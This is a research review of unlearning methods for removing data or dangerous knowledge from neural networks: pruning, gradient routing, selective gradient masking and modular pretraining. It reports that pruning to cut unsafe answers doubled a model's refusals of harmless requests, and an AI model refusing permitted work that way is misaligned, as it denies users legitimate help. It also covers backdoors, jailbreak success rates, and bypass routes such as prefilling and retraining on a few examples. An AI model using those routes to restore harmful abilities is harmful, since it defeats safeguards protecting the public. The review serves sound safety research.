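Exact unlearning means retraining a model from scratch without the unwanted data. It works by definition but costs as much as training the model in the first place. Approximate unlearning adjusts the existing model instead. Jia and colleagues tested four ways of doing this:

- Fine-tuning continues training on the remaining data, in the hope that the model will forget what it no longer practises.
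- Gradient ascent runs training in reverse on the unwanted data, making the model worse at it.
- Fisher forgetting adds random noise to the weights.
- Influence unlearning estimates how the weights would have differed without the data and changes them accordingly.

Jia and colleagues judged all four against the retrained model, comparing error rates on the forgotten data, accuracy on the remaining training data and accuracy on new images. They also used a membership inference attack, which uses a model's confidence to infer whether a given example was in its training data. They averaged the differences from the retrained model on these four scores to measure the gap between approximate and exact unlearning.

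A higher error rate on the forgotten data doesn't always mean better unlearning. When Jia and colleagues retrained a model without a random tenth of its training images, it still labelled about 95% of the removed images correctly, because it had learned from similar ones. A model that got them all wrong would behave differently from one that had never seen them.

### Prune first, then unlearn

In their main experiment, Jia and colleagues tried to make a ResNet-18 network forget one of the ten classes in a collection of small photographs. They compared the dense network with one in which they had set the smallest 95% of the weights to zero in a single step.

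| Method | Errors on the forgotten class, dense | Errors, 95% sparse | Average gap from retraining, dense | Average gap, 95% sparse | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 22.5% | 73.6% | 25.8 points | 11.5 points | 2.5 |
| Gradient ascent | 93.1% | 98.1% | 7.1 | 6.4 | 0.3 |
| Fisher forgetting | 79.9% | 94.8% | 5.3 | 2.0 | 38.9 |
| Influence unlearning | 87.8% | 99.5% | 5.4 | 1.1 | 3.3 |
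| Retraining | 100% | 100% | 0 | 0 | 43.2 |

Sparsity brought every method closer to retraining, and fine-tuning improved most. However, the retrained network lost three points of test accuracy at 95% sparsity, and gradient ascent did more damage to the classes the network was supposed to keep. Sparsity helped less when the network had to forget random images instead of a whole class. Fine-tuning's average gap from retraining then fell only from 2.7 to 1.9 points.

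Jia and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect an improvement. For gradient ascent on a single training example, the distance between the unlearned weights and the retrained ones is at most of the order of

η² · t · ‖m ⊙ (θₜ − θ₀)‖ · σ(m)

Here η is the learning rate and t is the number of training steps. The mask m is 1 for each surviving weight and 0 for each pruned one, so the third factor is the distance the surviving weights moved during training. The last factor, σ(m), measures how sharply the loss curves along those weights. Pruning removes terms from the distance and can only lower it. If every weight had moved equally far, keeping 5% of them would reduce the distance to √0.05 (about 22%) of its original value. The real reduction is probably smaller, because the largest weights survive and probably moved further than average.

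The formula sets an upper limit, so it doesn't guarantee that a sparser network will forget better. It also measures distance between weights, not between behaviours. Two networks with zeros in the same 95% of positions can differ only in the remaining 5%, whatever they have learned.

Sparsity alone was not enough in practice either. Iterative magnitude pruning, which alternates between pruning and retraining on the full data, produced the most accurate sparse networks, but unlearning got worse as sparsity increased. Jia and colleagues attribute this to the method's heavy reliance on the training data, including the data to be unlearned.

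They also combined pruning and unlearning in one step by adding an L1 penalty to fine-tuning, which worked best when the penalty weakened over time. With this schedule, a network made to forget randomly chosen images had an error rate of 5.35% on them, compared with 5.41% after retraining. Unlearning took 2.5 minutes, while retraining took 42, but test accuracy was about three points lower than after retraining. The penalty shrinks weights without forcing any to be exactly zero, so the result may come more from shrinking the weights during unlearning than from sparsity itself.

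In the experiment closest to a safety problem, Jia and colleagues trained a network with a backdoor that made it give a wrong label whenever a small patch appeared in the image. Pruning alone left the backdoor fully effective at every sparsity they tried, but fine-tuning on clean images weakened it more in a network that was 90% sparse.

### Can the zeros themselves reveal deleted data?

Unlearning usually changes only the weights left after pruning, but the deleted data may also have influenced which weights were pruned. In *The Right to be Forgotten in Pruning*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained and pruned ResNet-18 twice, once on all its data and once without 5% of it. At 60% sparsity, only about 58% of the pruned positions were the same.

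This evidence is weaker than it seems. If two random patterns each pruned 60% of the positions, about 60% of the positions pruned in one would also be pruned in the other, so the overlap is no higher than chance. Removing 5% of the data is unlikely to explain such a complete difference. Two training runs on identical data might differ just as much if they started from different random weights.

Xiao and colleagues propose a remedy called un-pruning, which gives the pruned weights new nonzero values, applies an unlearning method to the whole network, restores the pruned weights that end up largest, and prunes back to the original sparsity. After un-pruning, images reconstructed from the network were about 9% further from the real training images, which suggests that the network revealed less about them. But un-pruning also changes the surviving weights, so the improvement may not come from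 the new pattern of zeros.

The remedy also rarely produced a network close to one that had been retrained and pruned again. At 60% sparsity, five of the six unlearning methods closed less than 2% of the gap between the two networks, measured by how much their surviving weights differed. The sixth, Fisher forgetting, closed about 14%.

Xiao and colleagues also found that small changes in the mix of test examples could move a membership inference score anywhere between 0 and 1. One of the four scores that Jia and colleagues used may therefore be unreliable, though the error rates support the same conclusion without it.

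### From image classes to dangerous knowledge

An image class has labelled examples and its own output, but knowledge about viruses is scattered through textbooks, news and research papers. A language model expresses that knowledge through the same outputs it uses for everything else. Language models also may not tolerate enough pruning. ResNet-18 worked well with 95% of its weights at zero, but one of the Gemma models that Borobia and colleagues studied could no longer predict text after losing half of its weights.

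Even exact unlearning is less reliable for removing an ability than for removing a set of photographs, because a model may work out the same answers from the remaining data. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) came close to exact unlearning by training Anthropic models from scratch without text that a classifier had flagged as harmful information about weapons of mass destruction. This removed about a third of the models' above-chance accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities. The remaining above-chance accuracy may have come from both harmless science and harmful text that the classifier missed.

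Anyone who downloads an open model can train it further, so the most important question is how quickly the model relearns what the developer removed. None of the scores for the image classifiers measures this.

### Pruning away unsafe answers

Si, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Pruning Unsafe Tickets*, used pruning itself as the means of removal. They adapted the Wanda score, measuring the activity of a weight's input only while the model was writing its answer. They then divided each weight's score on unsafe answers by its score on safe ones:

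importance = (score on unsafe answers) / (score on safe answers)

The search pruned 10% of the weights in one matrix at a time, favouring matrices with high scores, until it had removed about 3% of the model's weights. The table shows the results for Mistral-7B-Instruct, with the success rates of automated jailbreaks in the last four rows.

| | Before pruning | After pruning |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 55.7% | 93.2% |
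| Unsafe answers | 22.8% | 1.2% |
| Harmless requests refused | 22.7% | 46.0% |
| Usefulness, out of 10 | 8.07 | 7.13 |
| GCG | 53.2% | 17.5% |
| AutoDAN | 45.7% | 0.7% |
| PAIR | 54.0% | 21.8% |
| TAP | 51.2% | 13.5% |

The pruned model refused twice as many harmless requests, so part of the safety gain came from refusing more requests overall. In two larger Mistral models, pruning cut unsafe answers from 24.2% to 4.3% and from 15.8% to 3.8%, while refusals of harmless requests rose by only about eight points.

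Pruning seems to have made harmful answers harder to elicit without removing the model's ability to write them. The pruned model predicted the text of unsafe requests as well as before, so it had retained knowledge of the subject. The clearest change was that the first word of an unsafe answer became much less likely, while stock refusals became more likely. Some dangerous details later in the answer, such as the word "nitroglycerin", also became less likely, so pruning affected more than whether the model refused.

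Prefilling the answer would bypass the largest change, but the four jailbreaks don't test this because they work only through the prompt. They also don't show what would happen if someone trained the pruned model further. Orgad and colleagues partly restored harmful generation in their pruned models with 30 examples. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) cite a similar finding that models pruned to remove a concept can relearn it very quickly. They suggest this may be because the exact subnetwork is so hard to identify after training.

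### Choosing the location before training

Gradient routing avoids that search and does not require weight sparsity. The developer chooses in advance which parts of the model will store certain knowledge. During training, the program labels some of the text as dangerous and blocks its gradients from parts outside the designated ones, so that text changes mainly the designated parts. The developer deletes those parts after training.

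Cloud and colleagues first tried this on a small model trained on children's stories, with forests as the unwanted topic. They compared it with RMU, a standard unlearning method that fine-tunes a finished model to scramble its activations on unwanted text. When they labelled every forest story and accounted for general damage to the model, the removal survived retraining on 64 forest stories only about as well as RMU's did.

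Routing did better when many labels were missing, beating even training without the labelled stories, which still left the unlabelled forest stories in the training data. Cloud and colleagues attribute routing's advantage to an effect they call absorption. Once labelled stories have built useful features in the designated parts of the model, the model uses those features on similar unlabelled stories too, which leaves less for the other parts to learn.

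They also tested a model with 0.7 billion parameters, routing 20 words related to virology, such as "virus" and "RNA", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting those neurons damaged the model's predictions of ordinary text as much as those of virology text. After a little general training and then retraining on two virology examples, the model's loss was still 0.18 above its original value on virology text, but only 0.03 above on ordinary text.

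Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a stricter version, selective gradient masking, in work connected with Anthropic. It has a different rule for each kind of text:

- Text labelled as dangerous can change only the designated weights.
- For text labelled as safe, the program switches the designated weights off, so the model learns to work without them.
- Unlabelled text trains the whole network as usual.

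Researchers trained a model with 254 million parameters on Wikipedia and treated biology as the dangerous subject. In every layer, they reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 MLP neurons for biology. They then deleted those heads and neurons and trained the model on a mixture of biology and other articles until it predicted biology as well as an ordinary model.

| How the biology was removed | Training steps to regain it | Biology text needed |
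|---|---|---|
| RMU, after ordinary training | 50 | 13 million tokens |
| Leaving out biology articles | 325 | 85 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 350 | 92 million |
| Leaving out biology and related sciences | 350 | 92 million |

Relearning therefore took seven times as long as after RMU, and as long as if the model had never read about biology, medicine, chemistry or the environment. It took slightly longer than when biology alone was left out, but that may be because the model was slightly weaker overall, as masking slowed general learning by about 6%.

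Some knowledge leaks into the other weights when labels are missing. In a test with English and Spanish stories, the remaining weights learned about as much from 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000, less than 1% as many. Leakage fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. But these models are tiny, and Shilov and colleagues judged removal by prediction loss, not by whether a model could help someone do something dangerous. A user could also paste the missing information into a prompt.

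Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, scaled the idea up to 5 billion parameters. They gave virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language a removable module each. In an 800-million-parameter model, they tested whether retraining on about half a million tokens would restore removed knowledge. Deleting a module resisted this roughly as well as filtering the topic's data out of training, but the retraining mostly reversed an unlearning method applied after training. The researchers expect more retraining to bring back some of the knowledge, even in a model that never saw the data. Anthropic has not used the method in any production model, according to its *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*.

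*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) describes a related method that directs updates from unwanted behaviour during reinforcement learning into a removable add-on.

### Moving knowledge in a finished model

Most developers already have a trained model and can't afford to train another from scratch. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) move dangerous knowledge within mixture-of-experts models that have already been trained. Their method, REX, finds the experts that the router uses more often for hazardous text than for ordinary text, and copies eight of them in each layer. Further training on hazardous text changes only the copies, while training on ordinary text changes only the originals. They then delete the copies and apply a light version of the unlearning method RMU to the rest of the model.

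The table gives accuracy on a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology, where guessing would score 25%. The arrows show the effect of further training on 250 million tokens of ordinary instructions.

| Model | REX | RMU alone | Original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 32.4% → 42.8% | 44.1% → 78.3% | 83.2% → 84.0% |
| Intern-S2 | 29.6% → 55.0% | 37.4% → 82.0% | 83.4% → 84.5% |
| Gemma 4 | 33.6% → 41.3% | 29.2% → 60.8% | 78.9% → 78.8% |

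This comparison favours REX. Jin and colleagues put the copied experts back before the further training and deleted them afterwards, which also removed anything those experts had relearned. The RMU models had no removable parts to hold what they relearned. The result shows that a developer can keep training a model without bringing the knowledge back into the public version, but not how well that version would resist an outsider's attempts to restore the knowledge, since an outsider never has the removable experts.

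The location of the deleted experts matters. In Intern-S2, before the RMU step, deleting the copies lowered the biology score from 79.4% to 64.3%, while deleting the same number of random original experts left it at 78.9%. RMU then lowered the score to 29.6%, so most of the removal in that model depended on changing shared weights. Intern-S2 was also the model where the most knowledge returned.

### Sparsity or location?

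In language models, the evidence suggests that the ease of removing dangerous knowledge or abilities depends more on where they are located than on how sparse the model is. Si and colleagues pruned only about 3% of the weights. When they pruned the same share evenly in a single pass, the model still gave unsafe answers 11.2% of the time and its usefulness score dropped sharply to 2.7. The models with designated weights, neurons or modules are dense.

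However, locating knowledge after training may not be enough to remove it. *LACUNA* (2026), a testbed that fixes in advance which weights will store certain knowledge, reports that earlier researchers found no causal link between targeting the weights that localization methods pick out and successful unlearning. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) suggests one reason. Methods that select parts of a network by their effect on the output can find the parts that express a fact but miss the parts that look it up, which may leave the fact open to extraction by other routes. Routing works better because it limits what the rest of the network learns, which leaves less to recover.

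Weight sparsity might still help if it reduced the overlap between dangerous knowledge and everything else, which neither filtering nor routing can fully avoid. Researchers could test this by training a weight-sparse model and a dense one until they know the same amount of virology, applying the same unlearning method to both, and counting the training steps each needs to relearn it. The sparse model would have to take many more steps to relearn it to justify its extra training compute, which is far above the roughly 6% that selective gradient masking adds.
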